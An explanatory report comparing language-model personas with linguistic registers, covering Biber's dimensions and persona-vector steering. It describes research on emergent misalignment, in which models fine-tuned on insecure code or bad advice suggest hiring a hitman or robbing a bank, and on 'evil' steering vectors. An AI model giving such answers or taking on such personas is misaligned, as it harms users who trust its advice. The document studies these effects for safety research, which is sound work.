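# Personas in Language Models as Registers and Genres of the Training Corpus

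## What are personas, registers and genres, and how might they be connected?

In research on large language models, a persona is the kind of speaker that a model writes as, such as a patient tutor, a sarcastic forum regular or a villain. In linguistics, a register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation or news reporting, and a genre is a conventional kind of text, such as a letter or a recipe. Linguists developed their terms to describe how people's language changes with circumstances, while AI safety researchers became interested in personas because some personas make an otherwise safe model give harmful answers. But both groups are describing variation in text, which is what language models learn from. A model's personas may therefore be, partly or entirely, the registers and genres of its training documents.

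### Predicting the next word

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In this stage, called pre-training, developers give the model the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article, some code or a forum thread, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually follows. The result is a base model. To make a chat model, developers continue with post-training, in which they show the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the Assistant replies they like.

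Pre-training needs no labels for who wrote what, but knowing about the author helps a great deal in predicting the text. Suppose a document opens by claiming that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the evidence. To predict what comes next, a model needs some estimate of what else a person who believes this would believe, as well as grammar and general knowledge. This example comes from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which also describes a toy version of the problem. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and consists of ten propositions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote which. Halfway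 through an article, a simple linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A propositions 89% of the time.

The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but each article by an A or a B is coherent, and the network learned to tell the authors apart because they explain the difference. Real web text is messier. Andreas concedes that some of it has no communicative intention behind it, and that automated processes wrote some of the rest. Anything that distinguishes the source of one document from the source of another helps prediction, including the author's beliefs, the addressee, the occasion and the kind of text. For example, the next few words after "Preheat the oven to" are fairly predictable regardless of who wrote the recipe.

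Several experiments have tested how much a model benefits from being told where a document comes from or what kind of document it is. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a label in front of each document. When the label was the document's web address, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark performance that a model trained without labels reached after 100 billion. Detailed, free-form labels for topic and format saved 20 billion tokens. Coarse labels, drawn from 24 topics and 24 formats, made no noticeable difference, and *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reported the same result. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), scrambled web addresses worked as well as readable ones, so the benefit came from knowing which documents belong together.

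This is decent evidence that a document's origin carries information a model can use, but weaker evidence that the broad kind of text does. Perhaps a label like "academic article" adds nothing because a model can already tell the kind of text from the first sentence. The data also matter, because Fan and colleagues used only web pages with high scores for educational value, a much narrower range of writing than the web as a whole.

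### Looking inside the model

While a model reads or writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text varies, such as from hostile to friendly.

Andreas describes the simplest known case, a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One of the 4,096 numbers in the network's internal state tracked whether the review was favourable, and it predicted the missing ratings (reduced to good or bad) with 92% accuracy. The network wrote glowing reviews when the researchers fixed that number at its maximum, and scathing ones when they fixed it at its minimum. Changing a model's activations while it writes, to see how the output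 changes, is called steering. Steering is an important check because a number can correlate with a property of the text without affecting what the model writes.

Most properties are spread across many numbers in a model's activations. To find a direction for a character trait, researchers can average the activations from answers that show the trait and subtract the average for answers that lack it. The result is a persona vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With an SAE, researchers don't have to choose a trait beforehand. They look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and then name it.

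### One letter, three perspectives

The definitions of register, genre and style that matter here come from the linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style* (second edition, 2019). In their account the three terms are perspectives, so a single text can have all three. Consider an invented letter:

> Dear Mr Hallam,
>
> I'm writing about the boiler again. You said you would send someone on Monday. Nobody came. Could you tell me when to expect them? I have two small children and no hot water.
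>
> Yours sincerely,
> Ruth Pike

From the register perspective, the notable features are the frequent use of "I" and "you" and the direct question. They appear because one person is addressing another and wants something. A news report on faulty boilers would contain far fewer of them. Biber and Conrad stress that these are differences of degree. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, and the differences run through the whole text, so an excerpt is enough to reveal them. They also insist that the situation comes first and gives rise to the linguistic features.

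"Dear Mr Hallam" and "Yours sincerely" are genre features of a letter. Each occurs once, in a fixed place, and only convention requires it. One generally needs the complete text to identify such features.

The short, blunt sentences with no connecting words are a matter of style. Another tenant in the same situation might have put everything into one long, apologetic sentence. If Pike writes this way in everything, it reflects her preference rather than the situation.

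Two details of this scheme cause trouble later on. One is that registers have no natural size. Academic prose is a register, and so are medical research articles, and so are the methods sections of experimental medical research articles. The other is that Biber and Conrad use a separate word, dialect, for varieties that belong to groups of speakers, such as a region or a social class. A persona is a kind of speaker. On the face of it, then, the linguists' own terminology puts personas and registers in different drawers. (Computational researchers are much less careful, and often use "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably.)

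Stance is the attitude a speaker expresses toward the topic and the person addressed. Pike's stance is impatient but civil. Suppose she replaced her last sentence with "I know where you park your car." The pronoun counts would barely change, and the text would still be a letter, but the stance would be threatening. An unsafe stance here means one that disregards or works against someone's welfare.

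### What researchers mean by a persona

"Persona" has no agreed definition. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses the word for a set of tendencies that is consistent across responses, such as agreeing with the user, and distinguishes these tendencies from the prompt that elicits them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses roles as its unit, listing 275 of them, including editor, jester and hive, and computing a vector for each. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) defines personas "loosely" as collections of correlated propensities. The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) requires a stable, recognisable profile with broadly coherent beliefs and values, which would exclude many characters a model can play. These uses share the idea of a kind of speaker whose traits hold from one answer to the next, and this report uses "persona" in that sense from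 here on.

The most developed theory of where personas come from is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay for the AI company Anthropic. They say the idea is not new and credit Andreas, the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist, Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, and Byrnes. According to the theory, a model learns during pre-training to simulate the many characters who appear in its documents, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

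The forum version of *the persona selection model* puts this in terms of probability. After pre-training, the model holds a distribution over possible personas for the Assistant: it might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, an input *x* with an output *y*, then acts as evidence. Personas that would have answered *x* with *y* gain weight and the others lose it. In Bayesian shorthand:

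P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(persona) × P(*y* | *x*, persona)

For any training example, we can therefore ask what sort of character would respond that way, and expect training on it to make the Assistant more like that character.

The essay qualifies this claim by allowing that models learn new skills in post-training, that the Assistant varies with context, and that a model sometimes drops out of character. It leaves open whether the Assistant explains everything, or whether the network could acquire goals that belong to no persona. Some evidence suggests that models reuse what they learned in pre-training. SAEs trained on a base model typically still work on the chat model made from it, and when researchers add features that are active on human sarcasm or secrecy to the Assistant's activations, it becomes sarcastic or secretive. But Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier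 to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate how common they are.

Two of the essay's observations bear directly on kinds of text. The first is that the Assistant can disappear when a text lacks the form of a dialogue. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, the model continued the line as though it were inside the file of a Jupyter notebook, a type of document that programmers use, closing the brackets and filling in the Python version. The second is that the Assistant's preferences can affect the user's words as well as its own. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised a harmless dice problem if a coin came up heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails, and stopped the text just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time,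 whereas its base model gave the two roughly equal probability across many variants of the test.

All of this assumes that a persona is a sort of person, an assumption that a commenter on a web forum has proposed dropping. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a list of project ideas from February 2026, calls for a good mathematical framing of the word "persona". The commenter suggested the distribution of distinct processes that generated the training text, where processes are distinct if telling them apart improves prediction. On that definition, "wikipedia article" and "academic paper" are as valid personas as any individual. This is very nearly the claim that personas are registers and genres. A good objection in the same thread was that a variable that identifies a document's context need not be an attribute that shapes a model's goals and values. The commenter then narrowed the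 definition to humanlike processes, which keeps the collective editors of a Wikipedia page and excludes an automated weather station. Nobody in the exchange offered data. To answer the objection, an experiment would have to show that the variables that identify context also shape a model's goals and values.

### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment made personas a safety problem. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests that did not mention security. Every answer was code without comments or explanation, and contained a security hole.

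As expected, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. Surprisingly, it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

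Three control datasets narrow down the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Broad misalignment like that of the insecure-code model? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no request for it | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No |
| The same insecure code, with the user asking for it (for a class, say) | No |

The last row is the most informative because the answers are the same and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the Assistant's answers in the training data matters more than their content. The persona selection model leads to much the same conclusion, because a person who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's code is probably malicious or contemptuous, while a person who supplies them for a lesson is just being helpful.

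The format of questions and answers also affects how often fine-tuned models give misaligned answers. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python strings, the rate went up, and some models that had seemed unaffected began to give misaligned answers. With a dataset of number sequences that a model had produced under instructions to be evil, the effect was strongest when the questions imitated the layout of the training examples. Some of what fine-tuning changed was therefore tied to the format of the data. The effect doesn't require post-training, since a base model fine-tuned on the insecure code also gave misaligned answers at a high rate. That model replied to everything in code, so the researchers embedded their questions in a small web application. They advise caution about those figures because a harmful answer and a piece of insecure code can be hard to tell apart in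 that setting.

### Three versions of the proposal

The idea that personas are registers and genres can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may be useless for another.

The weak version of the claim is that models learned their persona features from recognisable kinds of text. For example, a feature for villainy might come mostly from thrillers and comic books. It is trivial that the feature came from some kind of document, since nearly everything a model learns does. But the claim could still be wrong, because the documents behind a feature might come from all kinds of text and share only an attitude.

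The middle version adds measurement along register dimensions, which are scales on which texts differ in grammar and vocabulary. The best-known are the six that Biber derived in 1988 from 67 linguistic features across 23 registers, as *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) explains. Any text can be scored on each. If the middle version is right, a text's scores should help predict which persona features it activates, and steering a model toward a persona should shift the scores of the text it writes. This could fail even if the weak version holds, because texts like Pike's two letters would score almost the same although only one is a threat.

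According to the strong version, a persona is nothing more than a register, so a change of register in the training data predicts a change of persona. If this were true, a developer could count pronouns and verb forms in a dataset and know before training whether it would push the model toward an unsafe stance. The insecure-code experiment makes this look difficult, because the harmful and harmless datasets contained identical answers. A defender can fairly reply that register includes the purpose of a text, and that code for a lesson and code for an unsuspecting customer serve different purposes. But this difference is not visible in the grammar of the answers, so counting their features would not have revealed it. Registers can also be defined as narrowly as one likes, and if "code written by a saboteur" counts as one, the strong version becomes true by definition. It makes predictions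 only if the registers are fixed before anyone looks at how the model behaves.

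## How do corpus linguists map registers?

Biber's six register dimensions come from the book *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). It predates large language models by about three decades, so nobody could have tuned the scales to fit a model's personas. Biber studied how speech differs from writing and found that no single difference separates them. A letter to a friend is writing, for example, but its grammar is closer to conversation than to a government report. Biber therefore placed each text on several continuous scales, a method called multidimensional analysis.

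### From texts to dimensions

The analysis starts with texts from as many situations as possible. According to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, Biber used the LOB Corpus, which holds about 500 written texts in 15 categories, and the London-Lund Corpus, which holds 87 spoken texts in six. Neither corpus covered letters, so Biber added personal and professional ones, bringing the total to 23 categories.

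Biber called these categories genres in 1988, as some later work still does, but in his later terminology they are registers. Argamon (2019) points out in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* that most studies of this type leave out the structure of the whole text. For example, these studies count the "Yours sincerely" at the end of a letter as two more words, regardless of its position.

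A program then counts 67 linguistic features in each text. *Conversation and speech in American English*, a case study that repeats the analysis on newer texts, gives its counting rules. Some are word lists, such as the list of "private verbs", which express thoughts and feelings and include "believe", "doubt", "feel" and "know". Others match grammatical patterns, such as a missing "that" in "I think it's so funny". A few are approximate. For example, the case study counts any noun ending in -tion, -ment, -ness or -ity as a nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective), so it wrongly includes "moment" and "city".

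The program converts most counts to a rate per thousand words, so that long and short texts are comparable. In the case study's texts, nouns other than nominalisations occur about 210 times per thousand words, but "because" occurs only 1.35 times. If analysts added these rates together, nouns would largely determine the total. They therefore standardise each rate by subtracting the feature's average across all the texts and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely texts differ on it. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation above average, whether the feature is common or rare. According to the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores*, this step is meant to give every feature equal weight.

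The dimensions come from factor analysis. The 67 features form 2,211 pairs, and each pair has a correlation, which measures how closely the two features rise and fall together from text to text. For example, texts with many contractions tend to have many instances of "you" and relatively few prepositions. Factor analysis models these correlations as the result of a small number of underlying quantities, called factors. Each feature has a loading on each factor, normally between −1 and 1, which measures the strength and direction of their relationship.

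The analyst makes several choices, and pybiber's *Biber analyzer*, a guide to a free software package, describes the usual ones. The software drops any feature whose correlation with every other feature is 0.2 or weaker. The analyst keeps adding factors until another one would explain little more. The software then rotates the factors, a mathematical adjustment that makes them easier to interpret, and the analyst concentrates on loadings above 0.35 or below −0.35. The analyst uses the register labels only after these steps, to average the scores of the texts in each register.

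Finally, the researcher has to interpret each factor, since the data determine only which features are grouped together. One of Biber's factors combines the past tense, third-person pronouns such as "she" and "they", the perfect aspect ("had finished") and verbs of speaking such as "reply" and "promise". Biber named it "narrative versus non-narrative concerns" because all of these features are useful for telling a story.

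### The six dimensions

The registers in the last two columns are among those that scored highest and lowest in Biber's 1988 results.

| Dimension | Main features that raise the score | Main features that lower it | High-scoring registers | Low-scoring registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | Private verbs, contractions, present tense, "I" and "you" | Nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns | Conversation | Official documents, academic prose |
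| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | Past tense, third-person pronouns, verbs of speaking | None | Fiction | Broadcasts, official documents |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations | Adverbs of time and place | Official documents | Broadcasts |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, "will", "must", "if", verbs such as "urge" | None | Professional letters, editorials | Broadcasts |
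| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | None | Academic prose | Conversation |
| 6. Online informational elaboration | "That" clauses, "this" or "those" before a noun | None | Prepared speeches | Fiction |

"Online" in the sixth dimension's name means produced in real time, not on the internet. Some accounts add a seventh dimension, which Biber proposed tentatively. It rests on just two verbs, "seem" and "appear".

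The first dimension involves 28 features in the case study's list and separates registers most clearly. Twenty-three of them raise the score. Questions and the word "you" imply that there is someone to answer. Private verbs such as "think", hedges such as "maybe" and emphatics such as "really" express what the speaker thinks and how strongly. Contractions, missing "that"s and vague words such as "it" and "something" save effort for a speaker who has no time to plan. The five features that lower the score are nouns, prepositions, long words, adjectives before nouns and a varied vocabulary. They pack more information into fewer words, which usually takes some editing. For example, "I don't think they'll fix it" would score high on this dimension, and "the probable failure of the landlord's repair plan" would score low.

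A lecture slide in National University of Singapore's *DL Extended Services* (2004) gives approximate scores for registers on this dimension. Face-to-face conversation scores +35, personal letters +20, prepared speeches and general fiction 0, editorials −10, and official documents between −15 and −20.

The personal letters show why the scores are hard to interpret. Someone writing to a friend has as much time to revise as someone writing an editorial, but knows the reader and wants to chat. So a text can score high because the speaker is close to the addressee, because there was no time to edit, or both, and the total doesn't distinguish these cases. A model that writes warmly could get the same score as one that imitates hurried speech.

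*Conversation and speech in American English* finds a similar order in American texts, mostly from around 1990. Its 31 conversations average +29.0 on the first dimension, its 14 speeches and meetings +14.6, and its 80 samples of academic prose −9.2. The case study standardised the counts on these 125 texts, so the scores should average zero, but they average about +3. There must be an error somewhere, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures.

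The features of the fourth dimension are infinitives, conditionals, modal verbs and a list of verbs that includes "recommend", "request" and "command". A doctor's advice could contain plenty of these, and so could a charity appeal or a blackmail note, so a high score on this dimension isn't enough to identify manipulation.

### Scoring two passages by hand

Let *F* be a feature's rate per thousand words in a text, and let μ and σ be its average and standard deviation across a reference collection. Then:

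*z* = (*F* − μ) / σ

dimension score = (sum of *z* for features with positive loadings) − (sum of *z* for features with negative loadings)

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* describes a variant that weights the features by Biber's published loadings. The example below uses the simpler formula, which counts them equally.

Here are two invented passages of exactly 50 words each. A tenant sends the first to a friend:

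> I rang them again and they said Monday, but nobody came. You know how it is. My sister thinks they don't care, and she had the same people last winter. I'm staying at her place tonight because the kids need a bath. Do you want to come round after work?

The second comes from a landlord's handbook:

> Tenants must report boiler faults to the area office. The office will arrange a visit by an approved engineer, who will normally attend within ten working days. Tenants who remain without hot water for longer may request a temporary heater, which the office will deliver and collect at no charge.

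The tenant uses three first-person pronouns ("I", "My" and the "I" in "I'm") in 50 words, or 60 per thousand. The case study's average is 18.42 and its standard deviation is 20.26, so *z* = (60 − 18.42) / 20.26, or about +2.1. The table shows the same calculation for five features of the first dimension, using the case study's averages and standard deviations.

| Feature | Loading | Average | Standard deviation | Message, per 1,000 words | Message, *z* | Handbook, per 1,000 words | Handbook, *z* |
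|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | Positive | 18.42 | 20.26 | 60 | +2.1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Second-person pronouns | Positive | 8.69 | 12.54 | 40 | +2.5 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Contractions | Positive | 11.04 | 15.72 | 40 | +1.8 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Nouns | Negative | 209.61 | 71.20 | 160 | −0.7 | 280 | +1.0 |
| Prepositions | Negative | 95.02 | 31.70 | 40 | −1.7 | 120 | +0.8 |

The message's positive features add up to 6.4 and its negative ones to −2.4, so it scores 6.4 − (−2.4) = +8.8. The handbook scores −2.3 − 1.8 = −4.1. A full score would use all 28 features.

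A fifty-word message is far too short to score reliably. One more "you" would raise the word's rate by 20 per thousand words and the score by 1.6. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* considers the counts stable from 400 words, a length at which an extra "you" adds only about 0.2 to the score. Many answers from a chat model are shorter than that, so anyone who scores them has to pool several answers or accept a lot of noise.

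### Automatic taggers

Biber's own tagging program is not available to most researchers. According to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, however, an appendix to the 1988 study describes the program's rules in enough detail to rebuild it. Nini rebuilt it and released it as a free program that also plots texts on Biber's dimensions. Different taggers produce slightly different counts. According to Lancaster University's instructions for a scoring tool, scores would be fully comparable with the 1988 dimensions only if they were based on the output of Biber's tagger.

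Speed was the other obstacle. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two faster taggers. BiberPlus uses hand-written rules to count 96 features, including the original 67. Neurobiber is a neural network trained to reproduce BiberPlus's output on 42 million texts, including novels, news, product reviews and Reddit comments. It processes about 117,000 words and punctuation marks a second on one graphics processor, which makes it feasible to score a language model's pre-training data. Alkiek and colleagues estimate that eight processors could tag a web collection of 1.1 trillion tokens in 13.6 days, whereas an equally parallel older tagger would need 756 days.

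Neurobiber closely matches BiberPlus, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.97 or 0.98, depending on how one averages over the features. It will also have learned any mistakes that BiberPlus makes. More seriously, it reports only whether a feature occurs in a stretch of text, not how often, and it was built for 100-word stretches. This is informative for a rare feature such as a question, but nearly useless for prepositions, which average almost ten per hundred words and so occur in practically every stretch. The frequency of prepositions is among the clearest signs of informational writing. Alkiek and colleagues recommend BiberPlus for work that needs exact counts.

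### The open web

Biber's corpus predates the web, which supplies much of the training text for language models. The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) is a collection of web pages labeled by register. The labels include discussion forums, question-and-answer pages, encyclopedia articles, technical reports, short stories, interviews and opinion pieces.

Alkiek and colleagues ran Neurobiber on CORE and used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis, to find the main directions of variation. The second-largest component closely resembled Biber's first dimension, with forums and question-and-answer pages, with their pronouns and contractions, at one end and technical reports and encyclopedia articles at the other. The largest component grouped short stories, speeches and interviews with some opinion writing, so it mixed storytelling with the expression of personal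 views, which Biber's dimensions keep apart. Two smaller components also blended some of Biber's distinctions.

The contrast between involved and informational writing carries over to the web, but the evidence that the other dimensions do is weaker. The web test used a different statistical method from the original and recorded only whether each feature was present, so it was not an exact repeat. The fusion of narrative with opinion could come from the web, the change in method, or both.

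Web pages are also hard to label. Argamon notes that sorting texts by register requires definitions precise enough for annotators to agree on, and these are not always easy to achieve. A page on a travel blog may tell a story, recommend a hotel and sell a booking. Li, Dunn and Nini (2022), in *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages*, cite earlier work that asked people to judge the purposes of web texts and found that the purposes varied considerably, even within narrowly defined registers. Finer categories are harder to tell apart. The paper treats the whole web as a "macro-register", although nobody could name its overall purpose.

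### Sixty languages

If the situation shapes the language, as Biber and Conrad argue, the same situations should produce similar features in languages with very different grammars. Li and colleagues tested this with tweets and Wikipedia articles in 60 languages, including Amharic, Finnish, Korean and Tamil. A tweet usually has one known author and can serve many purposes, while a Wikipedia article has many contributors, is edited and aims to inform.

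For each language, the researchers took the 5,000 most frequent words, word pairs or short strings of letters from separate texts such as film subtitles and Bible translations. They used these instead of Biber's features, many of which have no counterpart outside English. They cut each collection into samples of 10,000 words and compared the samples' frequency rankings, with 250 pairs of samples per comparison. They included a general collection of web pages as a reference point.

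In all 60 languages, tweets resembled other tweets, and Wikipedia articles resembled other Wikipedia articles, much more than tweets resembled Wikipedia articles. Using similarity to predict whether two samples came from the same collection gave the right answer between 88% (Japanese and Hindi) and 100% of the time, and at least 95% of the time in 49 languages. The general web collection was the most mixed of the three in every language except Amharic and Haitian. It was also the least predictable. It overlapped with Wikipedia in English and with Twitter in Amharic, and formed a separate cluster between the two in Tagalog.

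Li and colleagues conclude that register variation is universal. Their evidence shows that these two situations produce distinct varieties in a wide range of languages, but it covers only two registers, which are quite dissimilar. A list of 5,000 frequent items also contains words about particular subjects, so some of the difference could be due to topic. The study also did not test whether other languages have Biber's six dimensions, because it compared whole collections rather than groups of features.

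### How far the dimensions depend on the corpus

According to Argamon, other researchers have found Biber's factors again in a variety of corpora. The results for CORE suggest that the factors recur less consistently, which is to be expected because factor analysis can find only the contrasts present in the texts it is given. A corpus without conversations or letters, for example, would show much less contrast between texts with many contractions and texts with many prepositions. The University of Bamberg's *Summary* therefore advises a full new analysis for any new domain, even though researchers can apply the 1988 dimensions to new texts without one.

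Training data for language models may be such a domain. Li and colleagues mention a comparison of two Czech corpora in which the carefully assembled corpus covered a wider range of registers than the one collected automatically from the web. Dimensions derived from web text alone might therefore miss some of the variation in spoken language. Using Biber's original dimensions avoids that problem and fixes the scales in advance, but it imposes contrasts from older British texts on forum posts and sales pages.

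SIGIL, a statistics course for linguists, shows that the counts remain heavily skewed after standardisation, with many values more than three standard deviations above average. A few texts with very unusual counts can therefore strongly influence the correlations.

### Variation within a register

Individual texts can score far from their register's average. The pybiber guide analyses 170 student papers, ten from each of 17 university subjects, and extracts three new factors. The subject of a paper accounts for 55% of the variation on the second factor, but for only 26% on the first and 29% on the third. The rest is variation between papers in the same subject. On the second factor, the ten biology papers range from −19.7 to +10.8. On the first, one sociology paper scores +29.6 while the other nine lie between −10.5 and +5.8. The subjects are hard to separate because all 170 texts are student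 papers, which one would expect to be fairly similar. Conversations and official documents overlap much less. But many of the personas that interest AI researchers, such as a careful adviser and a reckless one, would differ within a register, where averages are least useful.

Biber has come to a related view. A later editorial, listed on the publisher John Benjamins' *Douglas Biber* page, argues that previous concepts of register cannot adequately account for the variation researchers find within and outside textual varieties.

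Some of the variation within a register comes from the individual writer. Li and colleagues report, in a summary of authorship research, that the situation affects language more than the writer does. Two people's business emails typically resemble each other more than either resembles its writer's chats with friends. On that evidence, a map of kinds of text would capture more of the variation in language than a map of kinds of speaker.

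But Biber's features also help to identify individuals. Alkiek and colleagues used Neurobiber's output in a simple classifier to predict whether the same person had written two texts. Many of the texts were fan fiction, in which authors often change their style to suit the fictional world. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.78 for a neural network trained on 42,000 pairs of texts. So if a model's persona features matched Biber's feature counts, the persona features might be tracking either the register or the author's habits.

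### Stance that grammar does not mark

Many of Biber's features express stance openly. "I think" and "maybe" mark how sure a speaker is, "absolutely" marks emphasis, and "must" and "should" mark obligation. But people can convey an attitude without any of these features. Biber's 2018 paper with Zhang on persuasive web texts is titled "Expressing evaluation without grammatical stance".

Harmful advice can be even harder to detect from grammar than the threat in Pike's second letter. A patient could die from following the advice "You should never tell your doctor about the pills", but it scores the same on all six dimensions as "You should always tell your doctor about the pills", apart from a tiny difference in average word length. Both sentences contain two second-person pronouns, one modal of obligation, one adverb, one preposition and two nouns.

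## How are persona features found in a model?

Counts of grammatical features barely distinguish advice to tell a doctor about some pills from advice to hide them from the doctor. But a language model's activations may differ quite a lot between the two, so researchers can look for a harmful stance in the activations. Their method depends on what they know beforehand.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can compute a persona vector for a trait they already have in mind. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain and adapt it in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*.

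The method starts with pairs of opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints some of the pairs for "evil". One prompt ends with "Prioritize cruelty in your answers" and its counterpart with "Prioritize kindness and helpfulness". The model answers the same 20 questions under five phrasings of each instruction, which gives 100 answers per side.

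A second model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) kept an answer to a trait prompt if it scored above 50, and an answer to an opposing prompt if it scored below 50. Without this filter, the average would include answers in which the model ignored the instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also discarded incoherent answers.

Finally, the researchers average a layer's activations over all the tokens of the answers they kept, separately for each side, and subtract:

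*v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) over the cruel answers and (1, 2) over the kind ones. The persona vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Real layers have thousands of numbers, and each layer has its own vector. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through the model because earlier work had found middle layers the most effective for steering.

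Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so the subject matter should largely cancel out. Every other difference between the sets stays in the vector, even if it isn't part of the trait. If the cruel answers are also shorter or use "you" more often, the vector will include those differences. The vector also depends on which prompts are used for contrast. In *Steering at the Source*, every opposing prompt begins with "You are a helpful assistant", so the vector combines evil with distance from the Assistant.

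To steer the model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the vector to the activations *h* with this formula:

*h* ← *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector, *μ* is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and *c* sets the strength. With *c* = 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as a typical activation. Researchers can also measure a trait without changing anything, by computing the projection, (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖, which is how far the activations extend in the vector's direction. Other researchers have used persona vectors to screen training data.

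The procedure works for any contrast that someone can put into two prompts. *Neural Transparency* applied it to eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and formality. Linguists usually count formality as part of register, so finding a direction with this procedure does not show that it belongs to a character.

### Does the vector track the trait?

The basic check is to steer the model on new questions and see whether the judge's scores rise. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this with OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers also released copies saved during pre-training. A base model does not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers had the model continue a text describing a character called Alex who intends to cause harm. For each trait, they then steered the model on 20 neutral prompts not used for extraction and sampled ten continuations of each.

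They also extracted one "evil" vector from descriptions of what Alex would do, another from dialogue, and a third from narration, and tested each vector on all three kinds of text. Without steering, the average evil score was between 1.3 and 1.9 out of 100. The table shows how many points each vector added.

| Vector extracted from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
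|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All of these increases are statistically significant except the +3.7. The vectors therefore capture something that the three kinds of text have in common, which is evidence against treating "evil" as a by-product of one of them. But the size of the increase depended more on the form of the text than on the vector. The same vector produced about three to five times as much evil in dialogue as in narration. Individual answers also varied widely, with standard deviations of 18 to 35 points. Since the scores started near zero, steering must have changed some answers drastically and many hardly at all.

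The vector might also depend on who wrote the opposed prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) tested this by having several models write the prompts and applying the resulting vectors to LLaMA-3-8B. The vectors remained effective even when a small open model had written the prompts.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

To compute a persona vector, researchers first have to name the trait. In emergent misalignment, it wasn't obvious which trait to name, because it is hard to guess from a description such as "writes insecure code" that the model will recommend hiring a hitman. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore looked for what had changed inside the model.

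The researchers first produced additional misaligned models. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the sets with wrong answers. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

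The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. The autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

In this formula, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *z* is a number that shows how active that direction is. There are 2.1 million directions, but at most 64 of the *z* values are nonzero for any one token. Wang and colleagues call these features latents.

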